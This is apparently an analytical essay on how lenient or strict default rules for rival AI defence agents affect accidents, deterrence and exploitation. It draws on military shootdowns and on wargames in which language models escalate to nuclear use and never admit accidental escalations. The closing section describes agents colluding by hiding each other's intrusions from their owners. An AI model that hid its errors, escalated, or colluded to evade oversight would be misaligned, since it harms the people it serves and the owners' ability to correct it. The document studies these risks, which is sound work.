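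Blame also pushes officers toward firing too soon. The Stark's officers lost their careers for failing to fire, while American investigators cleared both the Vincennes and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. An officer who noticed this difference would fire on weaker evidence than the lives at stake could justify. The Tehran shootdown is an exception, since the man in charge went to prison. Holding fire can also hurt a navy's reputation. After the Stark attack, Iran called the US Navy a "paper tiger", according to The Press.

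Militaries have changed less after shooting too soon than after holding fire too long, at least in the American cases. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Central Command corrected a label but did not change the rules of engagement.

Alerts make either kind of default more dangerous for bystanders, because they raise the expected chance of attack before any evidence comes in. The Vincennes had warnings of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and the Tehran unit was expecting American missiles. An alert is often justified, but a crew that has already raised its estimate because of it should not then read an ordinary flight as confirmation of an attack. A would make the same mistake if it counted one intelligence report twice, first in the prior probability of attack and again when interpreting B's code.

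These errors have continued with newer equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had been defending against missiles and drones from Yemen, shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier. Both aviators ejected safely. Three days later, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijani airliner during a Ukrainian drone attack, and 38 people died when the plane crashed. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian missiles had exploded near it.

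Better connections between systems could prevent some of these mistakes. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with little access to data from other radars. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the US military's current plans to link its sensors and use AI to analyse the combined data. With that data, a battery might identify a silent aircraft as friendly. But if one model labels aircraft for every battery, its mistakes would reach them all at once.

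### Missing cases and missing opponents

These few incidents are famous because they ended badly, so they cannot be used to estimate how often either default fails. The 150 challenges in the month before the Vincennes fired are a better guide to ordinary practice. An owner who adjusted A's threshold only after disasters would have the same problem. If the owner also recorded every harmless encounter, A would have a base rate, and its threshold would be less likely to change sharply after each error.

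Another difference is that B's owner might study A's default in order to get past it. The airliners' pilots had not studied the defenders' rules, and the allied airmen wanted the Patriot crews to recognise them.

The Gulf did have some of this problem. Iranian and Iraqi military aircraft sometimes flew along commercial routes, and Iranian ones were known to use civilian transponder codes. American orders warned that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. A captain who took that warning literally could no longer treat normal behavior as evidence of innocence, so an airliner had almost no way to prove that it was harmless. A would be in the same position if it decided that an attacker would submit peaceful-looking code.

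## Wargames with people and with language models

In a wargame, players take the roles of rival governments in an invented crisis. They may try to outwit each other, whereas the pilots whom air-defence crews shot down by mistake were not trying to outwit anyone. The organisers can also record things that historians rarely know for certain, such as what each side expected the other to do and which escalations were accidents.

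### People with doubts about their own weapons

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to test whether doubt makes people strike first. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear rival. Each team played through a mild crisis and a more intense one.

The teams differed only in what cyber-attacks could do to each side's nuclear command system. Some teams had a way to hack the rival's system, some had a known weakness in their own, some had both and some had neither. A team with a weakness could not be sure that its weapons would still work if it waited, and many scholars had expected this to create pressure to strike first.

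Schneider and colleagues found no immediate incentive of that kind. Teams that could hack their rival posed the greater danger, because they became overconfident and favored aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. Teams with a weakness were also more inclined to let junior commanders or automatic systems launch weapons, which makes an accidental launch more likely.

This is mildly reassuring, since people in doubt did not rush to strike even without a rule telling them to hold. But they doubted whether their own weapons would work, not whether the rival was about to attack. The overconfident teams are a bigger problem, since a lenient default applies only when there is doubt. A could become overconfident in the same way if it read B's code and found what looked like a way to disable B.

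### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also had language models play wargames. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated in simulated conflicts, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

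Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a more elaborate test with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

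On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next action. It then announced an intended action (its signal) and chose its actual action, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. Payne gave each option a score that the models could not see: 0 for returning forces to their starting positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for full-scale nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

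Payne also added accidents. When a side's action reached the level of announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that action with an option one to three steps higher. Only that side learned that the change was accidental.

### Accidents that nobody admitted

Accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the affected model to consider telling its rival, but no model ever said that an escalation had been unintended. Some models saw an advantage in staying silent. After one of its accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that this gave it an opportunity.

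The rivals treated accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude's signals were unreliable and that Claude had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character rather than their circumstances.

The rivals' error was partly understandable, because models often exceeded their signals on purpose. Claude usually matched its signals when the stakes were low, but exceeded them in 60% to 70% of its more escalatory actions. Payne's figures imply that the three models took about 105 actions that scored at least 50 points above their signals, and even if all 46 accidents are included, they make up less than half of that total. In one of Payne's examples of the error, Gemini wrote that Claude had exceeded its stated intent in four of the last five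 turns. At the highest accident rate, the chance of at least four accidents in five turns is about 0.2%, so some of these actions were almost certainly deliberate.

A model that always gave its rival the benefit of the doubt would therefore have been wrong more often than right. But the rivals in Payne's examples gave no weight to the possibility of an accident, even though accidents were common enough to deserve some.

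An honest admission might not have helped much either, because a model that had attacked on purpose would also have had reason to call the attack an accident, and its rival had no way to check. A's owner could make an admission more believable by keeping a tamper-proof record of A's decisions for B's owner to inspect after a fault.

### Forecasts and deadlines

The models' forecasts were often close, but each model sometimes missed a large escalation:

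| Model | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | 6 too high |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | 43 too low |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | 55 too high |

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate aggression, while Gemini tended to overestimate it. Payne thinks Gemini's overestimates may explain why it responded so aggressively to apparent threats.

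The most damaging errors came in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 seldom escalated far, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in all eight. Its rivals had come to predict restraint. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might be hiding preparations for a major nuclear strike, but it still forecast only a threat. GPT-5.2 chose the last step before full-scale nuclear war, and an accident escalated that move to full-scale war.

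Claude made a similar mistake on the eleventh turn of a twelve-turn game that it had nearly won. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2 was losing its resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition, and that the prospect of certain defeat could push it past that threshold. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of which threatened the state's survival, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenarios.

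Even so, A may learn little from B's restraint in ordinary crises about what B will do when holding means certain defeat. A's owner has the same problem predicting A. If A has only learned a tendency to hold when in doubt, it may stop holding when it faces a deadline that its training never included.

### Threats without concessions

Threats seldom made the other side back down. The models issued 285 conditional threats, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, and their success rates were about the same. Nuclear strikes worked even less often. In Payne's detailed count, rivals de-escalated after 4 of the 28 turns on which a model used nuclear weapons or escalated further.

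Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7% of all choices.

Better forecasts alone would therefore not have settled these crises, because the two sides also needed a deal over the territory.

### Restraint against different rivals

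Restraint worked much better when both sides showed it. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies' trust, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the crisis escalated as far as a nuclear attack on a military base, and GPT-5.2 lost in 19 turns.

This fits the payoffs of the original standoff, but GPT-5.2 was not clearly following a lenient default. It often held back because it predicted that its rival would too, like the officer on the Stark who assumed that the Iraqi jet would fly past. At other times it correctly predicted aggression and still held back.

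Claude came closer to a lenient default in a game against Gemini. Claude was told that its rival was preparing a nuclear first strike and might launch within hours. It noted that its intelligence about the rival had significant gaps and that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to prevent. Claude returned its forces to their starting positions, and Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then escalated gradually and won.

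Restraint by one side did calm the other in that game, but the calmer side lost. In the same scenario against GPT-5.2, Gemini instead launched a full-scale nuclear attack on the fourth turn, after concluding that its chance to strike first was running out.

### How much the rules explain

Payne's rules gave the models little reason to be lenient. A side that held back lost territory to one that escalated, and the two sides could not both win. Payne compares the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

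The prompts pushed in the same direction. They cast the models as leaders of rival powers and, depending on the scenario, warned that they would lose their allies if they backed down or be annihilated if they hesitated. One side's briefing also described the rival leader as erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, so a model that blamed an accident on that leader's character was partly following its briefing.

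*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule that accidents could make an action more aggressive but never less. Accidents produced two of the three full-scale nuclear wars in the wargames, which is a good reason not to treat Payne's rates of nuclear use as a measure of how often the models chose it. The criticism matters less for how the models interpreted accidents, because the dangerous accidents in real life, such as India's stray missile, also look like attacks.

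Panda and Reddie (2026) object more broadly, in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, that wargames exist to study human judgement and that games between language models provide data only about language models. They are also unsurprised that models escalate, because the strategic writing that models learn from covers threats and resolve much more than how to end a war or accept a defeat.

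The first part of this objection is weaker for A and B, because they are AI systems too. But Payne tested general-purpose models that had not been prepared for the role, whereas an owner would presumably train and test a defence agent for months. A wargame can show that a model overlooks accidents or changes its behavior near a deadline, but not how often a real defence agent would do so, because the frequency in the game depends on payoffs and prompts that the designer made up, and twenty-one games are too few to measure it.

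### Later tests

Newer models also escalate under some conditions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompts emphasised coercion, while prompts that emphasised law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each round, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The outcomes were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the agents did not know how many rounds there would be.

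In the first round, an agent has not yet seen the other's behavior, so its choice is effectively its default. Of the 80 games, 52 ended in war, and 51 of those wars began in the first round. The models' defaults differed sharply. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in this version, while GPT-5 attacked most often across the whole experiment. In one game, GPT-5 justified its attack with the maximin rule.

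When Chupilkin let the agents send each other messages, the number of wars fell from 52 to 34. Nearly all the wars still began in the first round, before agents could read any messages, so the prospect of talking seems to have made more difference than anything they said. Wars in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, while wars in which only one side attacked rose from 25 to 27. Communication may have reduced the fear of attack without reducing the temptation to exploit a passive rival.

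Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested that temptation directly by having nine models advise a nuclear power on whether to strike an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt presented the scenario as an academic game. GPT-5.2, which had been passive in Payne's games without deadlines, launched in every English run, even when its side was already winning. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of English runs when its side was losing and in none when it was level or ahead.

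The language of the prompt also mattered. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. An owner who tested an agent in only one language could therefore misjudge how restrained it was.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers on nuclear policy from eight models. In crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, though the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Payne, however, reports nuclear use in 95% of games. A model has many chances to escalate in a game, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice. Their questions also did not reward the more aggressive side with territory.

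The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order. On crisis questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases, and in 24% it chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. If B were this variable, A would learn little from a single run of a perfect copy of B.

### Cooperative models in repeated games

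Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had earlier studied how language models treat cooperative opponents. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* reports seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the traditional payoffs, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. The models mostly played against each other and ten fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat. Higher-scoring strategies became more common from one phase to the next.

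Unlike the noisy tournaments between fixed strategies, these had no accidental moves. OpenAI's models cooperated persistently, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call "catastrophic in hostile environments". Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. In one tournament, Gemini drove out all but one of its rivals, including OpenAI's model. The language models survived every other tournament.

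Players had much less reason to cooperate in some of the tournaments. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament. At 75%, another round was so unlikely that defecting had a higher expected score even against an opponent that never forgives a defection, so generosity toward an opponent whose strategy was unclear made little sense.

Cooperativeness alone does not explain why OpenAI's models did poorly, however. In the final tournament, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was more cooperative than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and still did better against it head-to-head. Claude was also the most willing to return to cooperation after a rival exploited it.

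These models were small even by 2025 standards, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their main tournaments only once, so the differences between companies may not hold for current systems. Gemini also had to work out from its opponents' moves which of them it could exploit, whereas B can read A's code.

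## Exploitation and deterrence: what leniency costs against a hostile agent

If B can read A's code, it can find A's weaknesses without trial and error. For example, if A holds back whenever it is unsure whether an attack is coming, B's hostile owner can look up what makes A unsure, create those conditions and attack while A is still holding back. Improving the rule may not help, because B can read the improved version too. DUPOC exploits CUPOD even though nobody designed it to exploit other agents, and an owner who designed an agent for that purpose could presumably make it more effective.

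This matters when an attacker would gain if nobody retaliates. It hardly matters in the original standoff, where B loses 60 by striking whatever A does.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) proves a related result about an AI that gives public advice in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the advice always lets the defender find its best strategy, it also lets the attacker find its own, provided the attacker can solve systems of linear equations and any problem the defender can solve. A readable default has a similar drawback, because peaceful and hostile rivals read the same code. But the proof covers only pure conflict, and a peaceful B shares some interests with A. The paper also describes a game in which revealing part of the information helps the defender without helping the attacker. A's owner might likewise publish A's promise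 not to strike first and keep the details of A's sensors secret.

Experiments suggest that cooperative agents with readable code can still limit exploitation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some language-model agents to score well without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and let every agent read its opponent's previous program. Opponents without that restriction exploited them only moderately, and the cooperative agents often wrote defences against the programs they had read. But they had ten rounds to adapt, and A might have no further rounds after a disabling strike.

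### How much leniency deterrence can bear

Suppose an attack gains B an amount G if A does not answer it, and costs B an amount L if A does. Let q be the probability that A does not answer. B's expected gain from attacking is:

qG − (1 − q)L

The attack is not worth making if this is zero or less, which rearranges to:

q ≤ L / (G + L)

With G at 10 and L at 90, the limit is 0.9, so A could leave almost nine in ten attacks unanswered and B would still lose by attacking.

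Suppose A follows a demanding rule and answers only when two independent sensors both report an attack. If each sensor catches 95% of attacks, both will catch about 90%, so A fails to answer about 10%, which is far below the limit. B would lose about 80 on average by attacking, compared with 85 if A answered on one sensor's report. Requiring the second report weakens deterrence slightly but cuts A's false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.04%.

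The room for leniency shrinks as the prize grows:

| B's gain if A does not answer | B's loss if A answers | Highest chance of no answer that still deters B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 20 | 60 | 75% |
| 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 900 | 90 | 9.1% |

The second row shows the payoffs for the standoff in which a surprise strike wins outright. In the last row, the two-sensor rule narrowly fails to deter B because it misses 9.75% of attacks, though a rule that needed only one sensor would still work.

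All these numbers have to be B's own estimates. A government that expects to fall from power anyway may give L almost no weight, in which case hardly any rule will deter it.

### How an attacker can change the odds

The 10% figure applies to ordinary attacks, but B would look for an attack that the sensors miss. Under the two-sensor rule, B needs to blind only one sensor. With payoffs of 10 and 90, attacking becomes profitable once B can blind one about 89% of the time. With payoffs of 20 and 60, about 72% is enough.

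A third sensor would help. If A responded whenever any two of the three reported an attack, it would miss fewer than 1% of attacks and raise a false alarm about 0.12% of the time. If B blinded one sensor, A would only be back to its original rule. This assumes that the sensors don't share a fault that B can use against all three. Alternatively, A could treat a blinded sensor as a sign of attack, as NORAD did in crises, but then an ordinary fault or a third party that wanted a war could trigger a response from A.

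B can also divide an attack into steps too small to trigger a reply. Schelling (1980) warns that a rival may not expect retaliation if it commits its aggression "in moderate bites". Suppose B takes the prize of 10 in ten steps, each looking like a stray drone or a harmless scan. If A overlooks them all, B gets the whole prize without ever risking the loss of 90.

B can also destroy A's means of retaliation. If those means have only a 5% chance of surviving a first strike, q is at least 95% however determined A is to retaliate, and attacking is worthwhile for B even with the payoffs of 10 and 90. A can fix this with a backup that B cannot reach, but not with a stricter default. Some people do attack when they have such an opportunity. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that in one scenario of the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, between 11% and 21% of the teams that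 could hack their rival's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack.

Finally, B's owner can write code that resists analysis, though simple disguises achieve little. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced nearly every name in their programs with a random string, o4-mini's accuracy fell only from 88% to 84%. A large neural network would be much harder to analyze.

A could respond by denying the benefit of the doubt to rivals that choose to be opaque. Clifton points to the economists' "unraveling" argument, which explains how this might work. If owners can prove their intentions, the most peaceful will do so to avoid being mistaken for the rest. Silence then looks worse, so the next most peaceful disclose as well, until only the hostile stay silent. The argument fails if disclosure would reveal a weakness or if an agent is too complex to explain, and a hostile owner would claim one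 of those excuses. A should therefore respond to unreadable code with precautions such as isolating part of its network, because striking every rival it could not read would amount to a strict default.

### Striking first and striking back

A can be very reluctant to strike first and still be almost certain to retaliate against a confirmed attack. Deterrence depends mainly on that retaliation, while the possibility of a first strike drives the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling studied. A's owner can therefore require much more evidence before A strikes first without making an attack more attractive to B, as long as A can still retaliate if attacked.

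Because a reply comes after the attack, it also avoids the danger that expecting an attack will provoke one. But A could still blame the wrong agent, so confirming an attack has to include identifying the attacker.

B must also believe that A would carry out the reply. B has good reason to believe this in the original standoff, but not in a game like Chicken, where fighting back would leave A worse off than giving in. A fixed rule that B can read would make the threat believable again, but A might then have to carry out a reply that its owner no longer wants.

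Hardware might enforce the same distinction. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses "active shields", the engineer Eric Drexler's idea for weapons with a lock that lets them fire only in response to an attack. A rival would need proof that the lock was real and that the owner had few weapons without one. The owner could also fake an attack to release the weapons, and an attacker could hide a real one to keep them locked. A lock that disables a weapon inside another country's borders would be harder to fool, because it only needs to detect the weapon's location.

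### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat of full-scale war over a stray drone is hard to believe. Schelling's solution is to threaten a risk of war rather than certain war. He imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if a particular number comes up. The owner cannot stop the box, which runs until the rival gives in. He describes the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper, where a person may slip despite trying not to, rather than a cliff edge where someone decides whether to jump.

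Schelling thinks that keeping a rival guessing deters attacks only if the uncertainty is about events that nobody fully controls. If the rival is unsure only whether the defender will decide to respond, it may conclude that the defender would rather not. A lenient agent that holds back when in doubt therefore may not be able to rely on its rival's uncertainty to deter attacks.

Governments have trouble creating a risk of war that they cannot call off, but A's owner could write one into A's code. In the ten-step attack described earlier, if B gains 1 from each step and would lose 90 in a war, a 1-in-91 chance of war per step is enough to make the steps unprofitable. A would almost always let a step pass, and the threat would still deter B.

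But A also draws a number when it misreads something harmless. With ten such mistakes a year, the yearly chance of a needless war would be about 10%. A random threat of war is therefore a bad way to handle drones and network scans, which are the incidents easiest to misread. It makes more sense for provocations that are rare and unmistakable.

Schelling also argues that, beyond some point, reducing the danger of acting on a false alarm creates other dangers that outweigh it. He gives no way to find that point, but with the payoffs of 10 and 90, the two-sensor rule seems well short of it.

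### Does automation make retaliation more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a computer would carry it out. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to attack its forces with missiles or strike aircraft. The first version of the warning is vague. In the second, President Putin explicitly threatens a nuclear launch. In the third, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

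In a survey of 800 members of the British public, respondents estimated the chance of a nuclear launch to be about 12 percentage points higher under the automated threat than under the explicit threat with human control, and the chance of an accidental launch to be about 13 points higher. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, which used less dramatic wording, respondents again found the automated threat more credible, but it was not clearly better at making people back down.

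The results from 117 members of Parliament were different:

| | Vague threat | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a nuclear launch | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Neither difference between the automated threat and the one under human control was statistically significant. The automated threat still made members about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying Russia. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest members may have been less sure of their estimates or may have thought the unusual technology would give them a better excuse for backing down.

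For A's owner, this is weak evidence for automating retaliation. Automation made little difference to what politicians expected, and the threat in the scenario supported an invasion, so aggressors could use automated threats too. The advantage of explicit threats over vague ones was more consistent across the surveys, which supports stating plainly which attacks A will retaliate against, even if its rule for first strikes is lenient.

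### Commitments that collide

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can support both peace agreements and extortion. An agent that commits to cooperate whatever happens invites others to exploit it. They give the example of the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer some people blamed for its bankruptcy.

A commitment to retaliate can also fail by being carried out when it should not be. Hammond and colleagues note that a threat may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives owners a reason to remove the person who might catch a false alarm. They cite the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. The crew had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

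Two sensible commitments can also be incompatible. Suppose A's owner programs it to disable any drone that crosses the border, and B's owner programs it to strike any base that disables one of B's drones. Either rule alone might deter the other side, but with both in place, a navigation fault that sends one of B's drones across the border would lead B to attack A's base.

Owners may rush into this position. In a game of Chicken, whoever first commits not to give way forces the other to choose between yielding and disaster. Each owner therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has done, and this "commitment race" can leave both sides locked into a fight. In the original standoff, by contrast, it is an advantage to be the first to commit to restraint, because if A's owner provably commits to hold unless attacked, B's best reply is to hold too.

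Clifton warns that improving agents' ability to make commitments could make conflict worse overall, since it might encourage them to make more threats. He describes one remedy, a series of conditional commitments. If two agents find that their demands are incompatible, they bargain again before carrying out any threat. For this to work, both agents must recognise the clash in time, and a rival could provoke a clash on purpose to postpone a punishment it deserved.

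### Limits on leniency

An owner could try to keep most of the benefits of leniency while limiting what a hostile rival can take. The simplest limit is a cap, under which A gives B the benefit of the doubt only when A would lose no more than, say, 5 by being wrong. This assumes that A can estimate the damage in advance, and it fails against a patient rival. If B takes 5 every month, A loses 60 in a year, as much as it would lose in the war it was trying to avoid. The cap should therefore apply to total losses over a long period, and A should count the loss of a sensor or backup at the value of what it protects.

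Delay is useful when better evidence is on its way and waiting does little harm. Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses between interacting AI systems, like the temporary halt to trading in May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, but nobody can force two rival militaries to pause together. If only A pauses, B gets extra time to attack.

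Graded replies let A answer a small attack with a small punishment. If B gains 1 from a step and loses 9 when punished, A needs to answer only one step in ten, and a mistaken reply does not automatically lead to war. But B must recognise that the punishment is limited. Schelling says of a small nuclear reprisal that the exchange "may taper off, or it may explode", because neither side fully understands how the other will react. A punishment can also be too mild. If B gains 6 from an intrusion and loses 5 from the reply, it still comes out ahead and can keep intruding.

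A could instead let its leniency run out after a set number of suspicious incidents. Suppose a peaceful rival causes an average of two a year through random faults, and A overlooks up to five. The peaceful rival would exceed the limit in about 1.7% of years, while a hostile one could cause five incidents every year without a response. Lowering the limit would allow fewer hostile incidents, but a peaceful rival would exceed it more often. A third party could also fake the sixth incident. Once the limit is exceeded, A would do better to tighten its precautions or start answering small intrusions than to launch a disabling strike.

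A peaceful rival could keep some of these incidents from counting against it by admitting that they were accidents. None of the models in Payne's wargames sent such a message, and a hostile rival could send a false one. B's owner could make an admission more believable by giving back whatever B gained and paying for the damage, so that a false admission would bring no profit. This could work for a damaged drone, but after a disabling strike A might have no way to collect.

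### Paying to show restraint

Other signals are meant to prove good intentions before anything goes wrong. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not start a war to stop it from getting such AI. They compare four kinds of costly signal:

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
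| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The cost of building a base abroad |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The cost of maintaining that base |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would cost it its reputation |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the payment by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party |

In this situation, a payment reveals little about a state's intentions if the state bears it regardless of what it does later. Suppose the United States would lose 60 in a war, but could prevent the war by spending 30 on a show of restraint. A peaceful US government would spend the 30. An aggressive one would too, and has even more reason to, because delaying the conflict also preserves its chance to gain 50 later by dominating its rival.

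With tied hands, by contrast, a government faces a penalty for breaking its promise. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive government has no reason to break the promise, so the rival does not need to know which kind of government it faces, though it still cannot tell. Making the penalty large enough is difficult. A sum that looks enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and a government's aims can change once it has the power to act on them.

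Patell and Guest propose keeping a large number of AI chips in another jurisdiction, where the United States could use them remotely but would lose them if it broke its commitments. The United States might retake the chips by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival. Another proposal is a mechanism that automatically cuts power to a country's own military data centres if it strikes first. A rival that could fake evidence of a first strike could then disarm the country without attacking it.

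Patell and Guest regard these mechanisms as speculative and politically unlikely, but add that modest reassurance may be enough when a rival is uncertain. In the standoff, for example, B should hold as long as it thinks the chance that A will strike is below 60%, so a signal that lowers its estimate from 70% to 50% would keep the peace. Such signals reassure only a rival that is afraid, and one looking for a victim could exploit them. A's owner should therefore signal only that A won't strike first, and make clear that A would retaliate.

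### When cooperation is collusion

Cooperation between AI systems is not always good for the people they serve. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion, in general, as secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. They point out that several AI safety methods, such as having one system check another's work, depend on the systems not cooperating. A checker that leniently lets doubtful cases pass is failing to do its job.

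The conditions that help A and B avoid conflict can also help them collude. Transparency made cooperation easier in the tests by Duclaux and colleagues, where cooperation represents two agents that could report each other but do not. An owner could reduce the problem by applying the lenient default only to decisions about using force. When A's task is to inspect another system, A should report its doubts to a person.

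A and B could still reach an understanding during the standoff, for example by hiding each other's intrusions from their owners. From outside, this could look just like two cautious agents holding fire. Owners could record the agents' messages and keep the power to overrule either agent, but that power conflicts with some of the commitments that make restraint believable. B has less reason to trust A's promise not to strike first if A's owner can cancel it, but making the promise impossible to cancel leaves the owner with one less way to break up an arrangement between the agents.
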